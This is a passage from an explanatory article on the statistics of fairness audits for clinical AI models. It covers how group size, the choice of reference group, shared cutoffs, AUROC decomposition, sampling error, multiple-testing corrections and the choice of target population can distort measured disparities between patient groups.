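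This works well against false alarms from tiny groups, but less well for a group such as the 690 Asian men in the hospital notes. A 20-point deviation among them would be far too large to blame on chance, but the product would still discount it. The formula does not distinguish between a group that is too small to measure and one that is only small compared with the rest. Adding more White patients to the dataset would lower the Asian men's α without making their rate any less certain.

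A passing result is therefore ambiguous. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods on synthetic data with known disparities, lists three possible explanations for a passing result, all of which produce the same output: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small for the test to detect anything. Under subgroup fairness, an audit can also pass because a real and measurable disparity falls below the limit once it is multiplied by the group's small share of the data.

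The limit also needs a meaning that doesn't depend on the dataset. The audit of hospital notes set the limit, γ, at 95% of the largest product for each kind of word. The largest product always exceeds 95% of itself, so for each kind of word, at least one group had to fail unless every group had exactly the same rate. With a fixed limit chosen before seeing the data, all the groups could have passed.

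### Would more representative data show larger disparities?

After their subgroup fairness results, Andrews and colleagues write that because White patients are over-represented, "we can expect even larger disparities" in a more representative dataset. With two groups, this can be checked exactly. A group with share a deviates from the average by (1 − a) times the gap, so its share times this deviation is a(1 − a) times the gap. The product is the same for the other group. The next table keeps the rates at 10% in group A and 20% in group B and changes only each group's share of the data.

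| Group A's share | Overall rate | Group A's deviation | Group B's deviation | Subgroup fairness product | Ratio of group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.5% | −0.5 points | +9.5 points | 0.0048 | 2.0 |
| 83% | 11.7% | −1.7 points | +8.3 points | 0.0141 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 15.0% | −5.0 points | +5.0 points | 0.0250 | 2.0 |
| 17% | 18.3% | −8.3 points | +1.7 points | 0.0141 | 2.0 |

Moving a group's share of the data from 83% to 50% raises the product by 77%, even though no one is treated differently. The claim can therefore be right about this measure. It does not hold for the ratio of the two rates, which stays at 2.0, or for their difference, which stays at 10 points.

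Making a dataset more representative means bringing its group shares closer to those of the target population, which need not be evenly split. How much the measured disparity grows as a result depends on which population the auditor is targeting. White patients make up 82.7% of the audit's table, which gives a(1 − a) = 0.143. This factor would rise only to 0.158 if the target were Massachusetts in 2010, which was 80.4% White. It would rise to 0.244 for the United States in 2024, which was 57.5% White when Hispanic people are counted separately.

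With more than two groups, some products rise and others fall. The table below applies the subgroup fairness formula to the average number of listed words per record in the hospital notes. These are not the audit's scores, because the audit used the share of patients above a cutoff. The last column assumes that all eight groups have the same number of patients and that their averages don't change.

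| Group | Average per patient | Product at the audit's shares | Product with eight equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.458 | 0.0027 | 0.0005 |
| Black women | 0.499 | 0.0021 | 0.0057 |
| Asian men | 0.378 | 0.0014 | 0.0094 |

When each group's share is multiplied by its distance from the overall average, White men have the largest product of the eight groups at the audit's shares, even though their average is only about 1% from the overall figure. If the groups were equal in size, Asian men would have the largest product, and the product for White men would fall by about four-fifths. The average for White men, 0.458, is below the overall average of 0.463 at the audit's shares but above the 0.454 that equal groups would give. The ratio between the averages for Black women and Asian men is 1.32 in both cases.

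This assumes that a more representative sample would add patients like those already in the data. If the hospital's Black or Asian patients differ from those elsewhere, such a sample could change the group rates themselves, and the measured disparity could rise or fall.

### Choosing the reference group

An auditor can avoid using the overall average by dividing one group's rate by another's, but must then choose a reference group, and that choice can change the result. Suppose an audit accepts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and the rates of missed diagnosis are 12% for White patients, 14% for Black patients and 10% for Asian patients (invented figures). With White patients as the reference, the ratios are 1.17 for Black patients and 0.83 for Asian patients, so both pass. With Asian patients as the reference, the ratio for Black patients is 1.4, which fails.

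| Reference group | White patients | Black patients | Asian patients | Outside the accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.83 | None |
| Black | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Asian patients |
| Asian | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 | Black patients |

With White patients as the reference group, the audit detects no problem because their rate lies between those of Black and Asian patients and is close enough to both. The gap between Black and Asian patients is too large to pass, but the audit compares each group only with White patients, so it doesn't measure that gap.

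Group size matters here if the auditor uses the largest group as the reference, which seems a natural choice because its rate is the most precise. In most United States hospital datasets, that group would be White patients, and the auditor would find no disparity. At a hospital with the same three rates but mostly Asian patients, the auditor would find that Black patients are disadvantaged. The averages from the hospital notes also depend on the reference group. Every ratio falls within the accepted range when the reference is White men, the largest group, but the ratios for Black women (1.32) and Black men (1.27) fall outside it when the reference is Asian men.

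The direction of the division matters too. The demographic parity test given by Andrews and colleagues requires only that one group's rate divided by another's exceed 0.8. With rates of 10% and 20%, dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.5, which fails, but dividing the higher by the lower gives 2.0, which passes. Putting the worse-off group's rate on top therefore detects when that group receives too little of a benefit, such as referral to a specialist, but not when it suffers a harm at twice the other group's rate. Setting an upper limit as well as a lower one fixes this.

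Auditors can instead use the best-treated group as the reference, on the grounds that its care shows what is achievable. But small groups have the least stable rates, so they are the most likely to look best by chance. The auditor may then hold the other groups to a standard that no group actually receives.

The audit of hospital notes shows how choosing the reference group from the results can cause problems. Its results by race and by gender suggested that Asian patients, White patients and men were privileged, so the authors treated Asian men and White men as "non-sensitive" groups in the subgroup analysis. But their differential fairness test on the same data had already placed White men among the least privileged. A reader who accepts the differential fairness result has no reason to accept this choice of groups.

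An auditor can avoid the choice by dividing the highest rate by the lowest, which gives 1.4 in the invented example whatever the mix of patients. This ratio shows that a gap exists, and the rates used show which two groups are furthest apart, but not whether care is good in absolute terms. Andrews and colleagues note that two groups can have equal rates because both suffer a great deal of injustice.

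### One cutoff for everyone

So far the group rates have stayed fixed while the comparison changed, but a shared cutoff can change the rates themselves. A model usually gives each patient a risk score, and staff act on scores above some cutoff. If a hospital sets that cutoff to reach an overall target, the groups with the most cases largely determine where it lies.

Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for patients with the outcome centre on 1.0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, while scores for patients without it centre on zero in both groups. The model therefore separates patients with and without the outcome less well in group B. The hospital chooses a single cutoff for both groups that catches 80% of all cases.

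| Share of cases from group A | Cutoff | Sensitivity in group A | Sensitivity in group B | False-positive rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 82% | 66% | 46% |
| 50% | −0.12 | 87% | 73% | 55% |
| 10% | −0.30 | 90% | 79% | 62% |

When 90% of cases come from group A, the hospital can reach its target of catching 80% of all cases while missing a third of those in group B. As group B's share grows, the hospital has to lower the cutoff to keep meeting the target. Sensitivity then rises in both groups, and the gap between them narrows from 16 points to 11. The gap narrows because the hospital accepts more false alarms, which rise from 46% to 62% of patients without the outcome, and not because the model has become better at recognizing the condition in group B.

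The calculation depends on a group's share of the cases, which can differ a lot from its share of the patients. If group B makes up 17% of patients but has the outcome twice as often as group A, it accounts for 29% of the cases. An auditor who knows only the racial mix of the dataset can't work out how much influence each group had on the cutoff.

In this example, group B's low sensitivity is a real harm, and the audit measures it correctly. If the hospital uses a cutoff of 0.10, it will miss about a third of group B's cases, whatever the mix of groups in the auditor's test data. The results can mislead when the auditor changes the mix and then recalculates the cutoff. With equal numbers of cases from each group and a new cutoff of −0.12, group B's sensitivity is 73%, but the hospital does not use that cutoff. At the original cutoff, group B's sensitivity stays at 66% and only the overall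 sensitivity changes, from 80% to about 74%.

A cutoff that does not depend on the test data avoids this problem. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses a cutoff of 0.5 for every group when calculating sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag). This cutoff can still suit one group better than another, but it does not change when the auditor adds or removes patients.

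Audits of records can have the same problem. The audit of hospital notes set its cutoff for mistreatment at 10% of the highest score of any patient. A random draw of 500 patients from one group would include that patient about 2.5% of the time if he was one of the 20,317 White men, but about 98% of the time if she was one of the 512 Asian women. Most of the patients were White, so if the researchers recalculated the cutoff for their equal-sized samples, it probably fell, and more patients in every group would have counted as mistreated. The paper doesn't say whether they did. The two rankings may therefore have used different definitions of injustice as well as different mixes of patients.

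A review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, summarised by cancer.fr (2026), found that research on fairness in clinical prediction relies too heavily on measures that need a cutoff. The usual alternative is AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. *MIMIC-IF* (2021), an audit of models trained on MIMIC-IV, used AUROC partly to avoid requiring one cutoff for all groups and partly to handle a rare outcome, since only about 7% of the patients died.

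In the bell-curve example, AUROC is 0.76 in group A and 0.64 in group B at any mix of patients, which is useful for an audit. These separate figures are also much easier to interpret than a single AUROC for everyone. However, staff still need a cutoff to act on the scores, and AUROC does not show how many patients in each group a particular cutoff misses.

### Why the overall AUROC is not an average of the groups' AUROCs

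Statisticians call a measure of the difference between two sets of people collapsible if its overall value is always a weighted average of its values in subgroups. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) explains that a difference in average outcomes has the simplest form of this property, because the weights are the subgroups' shares of the population. In an example from *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026), two equally large subgroups have risk differences of −0.078 and −0.369, and the overall difference is −0.224, halfway between them.

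Ratios do not average in this way. Suppose clinicians miss a diagnosis in 5% of men in group A and 15% of men in group B, and in 20% of women in group A and 30% of women in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| Women | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Everyone, if half are men | 12.5% | 22.5% | 10 points | 1.8 |
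| Everyone, if 80% are men | 8% | 18% | 10 points | 2.25 |

The difference between the groups' rates is 10 points throughout. With equal numbers of men and women, the average of the men's and women's ratios is 2.25, but the overall ratio is 1.8. If 80% of each group are men, the overall ratio rises to 2.25 and the average, weighted by each sex's share, rises to 2.7. A ratio of group rates therefore depends on who is in groups A and B, but not on the sizes of the groups. Two hospitals could match in how they treat the men and women of each group and still report different racial ratios because one admits a higher proportion of men.

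Odds ratios, which the larger studies of clinical notes often use, are even less intuitive. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose a certain phrase appears in the notes of 50% of men in group A and 80% of men in group B, and of 20% of women in group A and 50% of women in group B. The odds ratio, group B's odds divided by group A's, is 4 for both men and women. If each group has equal numbers of men and women, the overall rates are 35% and 65%, and the odds ratio is about 3.4. This is lower than the ratio for either sex, so it cannot be a weighted average of the two.

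An overall odds ratio can depend on how often traits occur together as well as on each trait's share of the population. In one of the populations in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, two traits are each present in half the people, and the overall odds ratio ranges from 0.33 to 0.51 depending on how often they occur together. An audit dataset can therefore match a population's shares of Black people and of women but still give a different odds ratio because its share of Black women is wrong.

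AUROC fails to average for a different reason. It rests on pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, and in pooled data the two often come from different groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) sets out the arithmetic for two groups. Let p₁(A) be group A's share of patients with the outcome and p₀(A) its share of patients without it, and likewise for group B. Then:

Overall AUROC = p₁(A)·p₀(A)·AUROC_A + p₁(B)·p₀(B)·AUROC_B + p₁(A)·p₀(B)·X_AB + p₁(B)·p₀(A)·X_BA

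X_AB is the probability that a random group A patient with the outcome scores higher than a random group B patient without it. X_BA is the same probability with the groups swapped. An auditor who calculates AUROC separately for each group doesn't measure either term.

Because the formula multiplies shares together, a small group's own AUROC has very little influence on the overall AUROC. If the outcome is equally common in both groups and group B makes up 17% of patients, only 2.9% of the pairs come entirely from group B. About 69% come entirely from group A, and 28% are mixed. Suppose all four terms start at 0.85 and the model then loses all ability to rank patients within group B, so its AUROC there drops to 0.5. If the other terms do not change, the overall AUROC falls only to 0.84.

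The mixed pairs can also pull the overall AUROC outside the range of the group AUROCs. For example, a model might give every patient in group A a score of 0.9 if they have the outcome and 0.7 if they don't, and give patients in group B 0.5 and 0.3. It ranks patients perfectly within each group, so both group AUROCs are 1. But every group B patient with the outcome scores below every group A patient without it, so X_BA is zero. If the outcome is equally common in both groups and 83% of patients are in group A, the overall AUROC is 0.86. Making the groups equal in size lowers it to 0.75, even though no patient's score changes, because more of the pairs are the kind the model ranks wrongly.

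The overall AUROC can also overstate how well a model distinguishes between patients in the same group. A model that uses only group membership cannot rank patients within either group, so its AUROC is 0.5 in each. If 20% of group B and 10% of group A have the outcome, and the model gives everyone in group B the higher score, the overall AUROC is 0.57 when group B makes up 17% of patients and 0.60 when the groups are equal in size. Both figures exceed 0.5 only because the outcome rates differ between the groups.

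*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) extends the arithmetic to any number of groups. It is presented as the first formal decomposition of this kind, though the two-group version appeared three years earlier. A low AUROC within a group means the model does poorly at separating members who are at risk from those who are not. When the value between two groups is low, the model misranks patients from one group relative to patients from the other, which matters when they compete for the same beds or nurse's time. Eight groups produce 8 within-group values and 56 between-group values, and if the groups are equal in size, seven-eighths of the overall AUROC comes from pairs of patients in different groups.

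## How much of a gap between groups could be chance?

The worked examples so far assumed the auditor knew each group's rate exactly. In practice an auditor has a sample of patients, and another sample from the same hospital would give somewhat different rates. This sampling error is larger in small groups, even when the dataset's racial mix matches its target population. It differs from the "sample size bias" of Zhioua and colleagues, which arises when a model has too few patients to learn from. They found that when the data contain a large disparity, models trained on small samples tend to understate it. Too few patients in the test data, by contrast, usually make disparities look larger.

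### Precision depends on the number of cases

Auditors calculate sensitivity only from patients with the outcome, so including more patients without the outcome doesn't make the estimate more precise. If a group has m patients with the outcome and the true sensitivity in that group is p, the estimate's standard error, or typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/m).

Suppose a model catches 80% of cases in every group. The standard error of the measured sensitivity is √(0.16/300) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points, in the largest group, which has 300 cases, and √(0.16/20) = 0.089, or 8.9 points, in the smallest, which has 20. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the auditor will usually see a sensitivity between 75% and 85% in the largest group and between 62% and 98% in the smallest.

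A group can have a fair number of patients but very few cases. A typical test set from Röösli and colleagues' MIMIC-III cohort would include about 87 Asian patients. If 11.6% of them died, as in the cohort overall, sensitivity would be estimated from about 10 deaths. At a true sensitivity of 80%, the standard error would be 13 percentage points. The false-positive rate would be estimated from the other 77 patients, and at a true rate of 10%, its standard error would be 3.4 points.

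### Identical groups still show a gap

In this example, the groups with 300 and 20 cases will appear about 7 points apart on average, even though the model performs equally well on both. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, because the gap between the best and worst group can't be negative.

The gap expected by chance grows with the number of groups, since each added group could have an unusually high or low estimate. The table gives the approximate average gap between the highest and lowest estimates when the true sensitivity is 80% in every group.

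| Number of groups | 100 cases in each group | 800 cases split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 8.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 8 | 11.4 points | 11.4 points |
| 16 | 14.1 points | 20.0 points |

The last column more closely resembles an intersectional audit, where the auditor divides the same patients into smaller and smaller groups. Going from 2 groups to 16 raises the average gap from 2 points to 20 without any change in the model.

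Small groups also tend to rank both highest and lowest. If the true sensitivity is 80%, a group with 20 cases has about a 20% chance of showing a sensitivity of 90% or more, and about the same chance of showing 70% or less. A group with 300 cases will almost never be that far off. In an audit with several small groups, one will probably look privileged and another disadvantaged.

A ranking that reflects luck should change when the auditor looks at different patients. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) ranked 158 patient groups from MIMIC-IV and 208 other hospitals by an index that combined each group's death rate with the difference between two models' AUROCs in that group. The index therefore measured disagreement between models, not unfairness itself. The ranking had almost no correlation (0.03) with a ranking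 by the AUROC difference alone in a separate part of the data. Only the first ranking used death rates, which may explain some of the mismatch, but Adu Bonsu treats it as a sign that the order of the groups is unstable.

### What a 1% tolerance flags

The differential fairness test in the audit of hospital notes required the ratio of two groups' rates to lie between about 0.99 and 1.01. Suppose two groups have 500 people each, and the true rate of being above the cutoff is 20% in both. Each group will have about 100 people above the cutoff, give or take 9. The ratio passes only if the two counts are equal or, when both are at least 100, differ by one. About 94% of such comparisons would therefore fail by chance, even though the true rates are equal.

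The standard error of the ratio's logarithm gives the same answer. With n people per group, this error is √(2(1 − p)/(np)) = √(1.6/100) = 0.126, more than twelve times the tolerance of 0.01. For two identical groups to pass 95% of the time, each would need about 307,000 people, which is more than the number of hospitalised patients in MIMIC-IV.

A looser tolerance helps, but no single tolerance suits every group size. If the auditor accepts any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25, about 8% of comparisons between identical groups of 500 fail, as do about 43% of comparisons between identical groups of 100. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes fixed tolerances for treating a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000, and adds that they can miss small gaps in large groups even when the evidence for those gaps is strong.

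A count of violations therefore means little until the auditor works out how many to expect when the groups don't differ. If every group in the audit of hospital notes had a true rate of 20%, about 99 of the 112 comparisons would still be violations with groups of the audit's sizes, so the 110 it reported are weak evidence of unequal treatment. The comparisons also overlap. Each of the eight groups appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so one unusual estimate can produce seven violations for a single kind of word.

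### Fairness measures that are biased by sample size

Many audits condense the results for all groups into one number, such as the highest rate minus the lowest. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries and found that all overestimate the true disparity on average. In one simulation they divided 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A model can therefore look more unfair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

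For the variance between groups, they derived the size of the error:

Average observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The groups with 300 and 20 cases have squared standard errors of 0.0005 and 0.0080, which average 0.0043, with almost all of that coming from the smaller group. Even though the groups' true sensitivities are identical, the auditor will on average find a variance of 0.0043 between their measured sensitivities, equivalent to a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

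Lum and colleagues correct the estimated variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error, and they set any negative result to zero. A common way to calculate an interval for the corrected estimate is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result. Redrawing adds sampling error to the error already in the data, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap result. In simulations with 100 groups with no true differences, 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero more than 99% of the time with this extra correction and never without it.

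The correction can change a conclusion. In a standard dataset of census records, the sensitivity of a model that predicted high incomes seemed to differ by race and by age. After the double correction, the intervals for both differences included zero.

Calibration error has a similar bias. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts patients into bins by predicted risk, takes the absolute difference between the predicted and observed rates in each bin, and averages these differences. Absolute differences can't cancel, so random error tends to inflate the result. Suppose a model correctly gives every patient in a bin a 20% risk. With 300 patients in the bin, the observed rate will be about 1.8 points away from 20% on average. With 20 patients it will be about 7 points away, so the model will tend to look worse calibrated for the smaller group.

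In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) studied a Brazilian set of skin-lesion photographs with about 20 light-skinned cases for every dark-skinned one. Their model separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, but by several measures it appeared worse calibrated for dark skin. When they cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, the calibration differences disappeared.

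That result alone is ambiguous, because a smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore simulated a million cases with known calibration. Expected calibration error rose when they kept only 10% of the test cases, which confirmed that the measure itself was biased. The effect was strongest for well-calibrated models, and developers now often recalibrate models before using them.

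*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) proposes a calibration measure with much less of this bias, but the measure can't make up for missing data. One of the paper's case studies, on predicting reoffending among young people in Catalonia, analysed 41 groups with at least 100 people each in the test set. The estimates for small groups were still too uncertain to draw conclusions about fairness. A second case study, on depression, used a far larger national registry and a minimum of 2,000 people per group. It found clear differences between groups, with AUROCs from 0.6 to 0.75.

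### Intervals and minimum group sizes

The simplest remedy is to report an interval for every group. Wilson's method works reasonably well in small samples. If a model catches 16 of 20 cases, or 80%, the method gives a 95% interval of 58% to 92%. For 240 of 300 cases, which is also 80%, the interval is 75% to 84%. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* recommends reporting these intervals separately for each group, without reducing them to a difference or ratio, so that clinicians can judge which gaps matter.

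When groups are small, auditors should avoid the textbook interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate. If the model catches all 20 cases in a group, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Wilson's method gives an interval of 84% to 100%.

Ferrara and colleagues compare the rate of favorable decisions in one group with the rate among everyone else. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions, the researchers use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data.

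A group can be too small for an audit to detect any disadvantage. If 10% of patients get a referral, a group needs at least 35 people before a complete absence of referrals counts as evidence of unfairness. The chance that all 35 miss out at that rate is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. In a group of 20 the chance is 12%, so even a hospital that never referred anyone from that group would pass the test.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds the interval into the fairness score by counting only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. A 20-point gap with an interval from 5 to 35 points scores 5, and the same gap with an interval from −2 to 42 scores 0. This prevents false alarms, but a hospital can get a better score by having fewer minority patients in its test data, because less data means wider intervals.

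Many auditors instead drop groups below a minimum size or merge them into "other". That removes unstable estimates, along with many of the patients an intersectional audit is meant to protect. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Only 6 of the 620 women over 80 were Hispanic, and nearly half of the 32 groups by gender, age and race had fewer than 25 patients.

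### Permutation tests and multiple comparisons

A permutation test estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the patients, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) applied the test to fairness. The test suits the gap between the best and worst groups well, because the shuffled groups keep their original sizes and so are as likely as the real groups to show a gap by chance.

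A permutation test can still miss real gaps. In simulations with 500 people, *FairTree* (2026) found that one such test had low power (a low chance of detecting a real difference), whether the smaller group made up 10% or 50% of the sample. Another kind of test kept high power when that group made up only 20%.

Testing many groups brings back the problem of false alarms. If an auditor runs 112 tests and accepts a 5% risk of error in each, an average of 5.6 will find a difference where none exists. There are several ways to correct for this:

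- The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.00045. This limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it makes real gaps much harder to detect.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that the auditor reports. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and applies a less strict limit at each step.
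- The Romano–Wolf correction resamples the patients to account for overlap between groups, such as "women" and "Black women".

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) takes a related approach and calculates bounds that hold for many groups at once. It audits 58 combinations of race, gender and age in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

None of these corrections makes a small group more informative. Adu Bonsu used the Romano–Wolf correction and reported that 75% of groups defined by one trait had enough data to detect the differences of interest, compared with 31% of groups defined by two traits and none of those defined by three. The corrections also rely on accurate p-values, which are hard to get in small samples. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no true difference, the study's detection method found a difference 61% of the time, about twice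 as often as large-sample theory predicted.

Auditors who search the data for the worst-treated group need to be even more careful, because the search favors groups whose estimates are extreme by chance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses such a search and describes the gaps it finds as exploratory. Measuring those gaps again in new patients would give a less biased estimate of their size.

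### Borrowing strength across groups

Another approach uses information from other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. In its simplest form, called shrinkage, the auditor moves each group's estimate towards the overall rate:

New estimate = overall rate + w × (group's estimate − overall rate), where w = true variance between groups / (true variance between groups + squared standard error)

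Suppose the true sensitivities vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the overall rate is 80%. If a group with 20 cases has an observed sensitivity of 60%, the weight on its own result, w, is 0.24 and the new estimate is 75%. If a group with 300 cases has the same observed sensitivity, w is 0.82 and the new estimate is 64%. The variance of the true sensitivities also has to be estimated from the data. An auditor who uses the variance of the observed sensitivities without subtracting the part due to sampling error will shrink the estimates too little.

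Shrinkage reduces the average error of the estimates across groups, but it can hide a serious problem in a small group. If the model really catches only 60% of cases in the group with 20, an estimate of 75% makes the model look much safer for that group than it is.

Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version. Their regression estimates the rate for elderly Hispanic women partly from other elderly patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. It also includes a term for the specific combination, so the estimate can still reflect a strong enough pattern in that group. In their tests, this method was considerably more accurate than analysing each group separately, especially for small groups.

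The extra information can also come from outside the hospital. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) add external records that list patients' characteristics and groups but not their outcomes or the model's predictions. They apply the method to a risk model that a large health system in the Midwestern United States used during the COVID-19 pandemic.

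### The KAISEN audit procedure

*KAISEN*, released in July 2026, combines several of these remedies in a five-step procedure and tests when each step fails. The tests use 12,000 simulated patients for each of 16 diseases, with 15 social and demographic traits such as race, income and insurance. Because the patients are simulated, the results show how the procedure behaves but don't measure the size of disparities in real hospitals.

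1. The auditor divides patients into groups, flags those below a minimum size and calculates the power to detect a gap.
2. The auditor measures AUROC, calibration and error rates in each group. The main result is the larger of two gaps, one in sensitivity and one in the false-positive rate. A permutation test shuffles group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome, and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction covers all the diseases and traits.
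3. The auditor looks for the cause by changing features that may act as stand-ins for group membership and by comparing prediction errors. A simulated dataset without any built-in disparity serves as a control.
4. The auditor recalibrates the model for each group, then chooses a separate cutoff for each group to narrow the gap in error rates.
5. After the model enters use, the auditor tracks the gap in successive batches of 1,200 patients and raises an alarm if it widens.

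In the second step, the size of a gap was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for it. The gap by race averaged 27 points but was statistically significant in only 11 of the 16 diseases, because the smallest racial group had about nine patients with the outcome. The gap by food security was 19 points but was significant in all 16, with about 123 such patients in the smaller group. Race combined with insurance had the largest gap, 70 points, but it is not claimed as a finding because its smallest group had about three patients with the outcome and no test had been planned for it.

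They then divided each gap by the smallest gap they could reliably detect given the number of cases in the smallest group. This raised the correlation between a trait's gap and the number of diseases in which it was significant from 0.56 to 0.78. The detectable gap is only a rough guide. For disability it was 17 points, but an observed gap of about 10 points was significant in every disease, probably because the test also includes gaps in false-positive rates, which are calculated from more patients.

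The later steps also failed in some tests. The third step identified the cause correctly in all 144 standard cases. When the creators gave it the wrong stand-in features, it missed the true cause in all 48 cases and reported no material disparity in 36 of them, without any warning. In the fourth step, separate cutoffs narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, by an average of 29 points. Recalibration alone narrowed it in only 19, though it improved calibration in 33. At a middle alarm setting, the monitoring step detected 40 of 48 simulated deteriorations and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, so an alarm level that works at one hospital may not work at another.

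*KAISEN* warns that failing to detect a gap is not evidence of equality. The gap it found between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease, but its data could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. It therefore recommends reporting the number of cases in the smallest group and the smallest detectable gap beside every result.

To support a claim of equality, an auditor needs a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance. For the groups with 300 and 20 cases, the interval extends about 18 points either side of the observed difference, which is too wide to rule out a serious gap. Even if the observed sensitivity were 80% in both groups, the auditor would need about 490 cases in each to rule out a difference of more than 5 points. If one patient in ten has the outcome, that means about 4,900 patients in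 each group.

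## Which population should the records represent, and can sampling or weighting achieve it?

Adding patients makes each group's rate more precise, but it does not help if the patients do not represent the target population. *To weight or not to weight?* makes this point about biobanks, collections of biological samples linked to medical records. Its two basic questions, who is in the data and what the target population is, apply to any audit.

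### Choosing the target population

An auditor of hospital records has at least four candidates.

| Target population | Question it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Is a widely used tool fair nationally? | One hospital's patients may differ from others in unrecorded ways |
| The hospital's area | Does the hospital serve all its neighbors? | People who never come leave no records |
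| People with the disease | Do those who need treatment get it? | Only diagnosed people can be counted |
| The patients a tool will serve | Will the model work equally well here? | People who already avoid the hospital are left out |

In *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues argue that the target population should at least be the one on which the model is used, not the one that supplied the training data. They add that this may not be enough, because if women stop applying to a firm that they know seldom hires them, the firm's decisions can look fair among the people who still apply. Similarly, a hospital that some residents avoid because of past mistreatment could pass an audit of its own patients.

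A census is a poor standard for records of a disease that affects groups unequally. Suppose 20% of an area's residents belong to group B, and a disease affects 4% of group B and 2% of everyone else. Group B then makes up a third of the people with the disease. A disease registry in which 20% of the patients belong to group B would match the census but under-represent group B.

The racial mix of the target population changes the overall rate but not the rate within each racial group. An auditor who reports only group rates therefore does not need to specify the mix, but still has to say which patients in each group the rates describe.

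*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises developers to define the target population by clinical and demographic traits, then report how far the dataset differs from it, including in disease prevalence.

### What "representative" can mean

Like Chasalow and Levy, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish samples that match a population's proportions, samples that cover its variety and samples of typical cases. Their paper, *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, also suggests ways to measure each. Of the 108 papers they reviewed that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, 66 appealed to coverage and only 15 to matching proportions. Ten claimed to be representative without justification.

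Matching the population conflicts with including enough patients from each group. If 3% of a population is Asian, a representative sample of 1,000 patients contains about 30 Asian patients, too few for most audits. A sample with 250 patients from each of four groups covers all four much better, but its overall average does not describe any real population.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring coverage with entropy, −Σ s log s, where s is each group's share. The score is highest when all groups are equal in size. For the White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients in Röösli and colleagues' MIMIC-III cohort, it is 0.60, against a maximum of 1.39 for four groups. An auditor also needs the counts, because the formula uses only shares and a dataset with just ten patients from each group would score 1.39.

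Surveys often oversample small groups and then weight the answers back to the population's proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study of suicide attempts that used a national survey that oversampled Black, Hispanic and young adults. The extra participants make the estimated rates for those groups more precise, and the weights correct the national average. Oversampling requires control over recruitment, which an auditor of existing hospital records doesn't have.

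Some epidemiologists reject the general goal of matching a sample to a population. They consider a sample representative only if it suits the particular question, a view that *Predictive Representativity* (2025) calls purpose-driven. To find out whether clinicians treat equally ill patients from different groups differently, an auditor needs comparable patients from each group, and a sample that mirrors the national population may contain too few of them. *Predictive Representativity* adds that even a perfect sample of one population cannot show how a model will perform in another.

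In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025) say that anyone planning to collect more data should first ask "representation for whom" and for what purpose. In their study of models for detecting diabetes and heart disease early, better representation of age groups looked likely to narrow gaps in performance, but the gaps by sex and education appeared unrelated to representation. Collecting more data also has drawbacks for the people it describes, including more surveillance, so the expected benefit should be clear.

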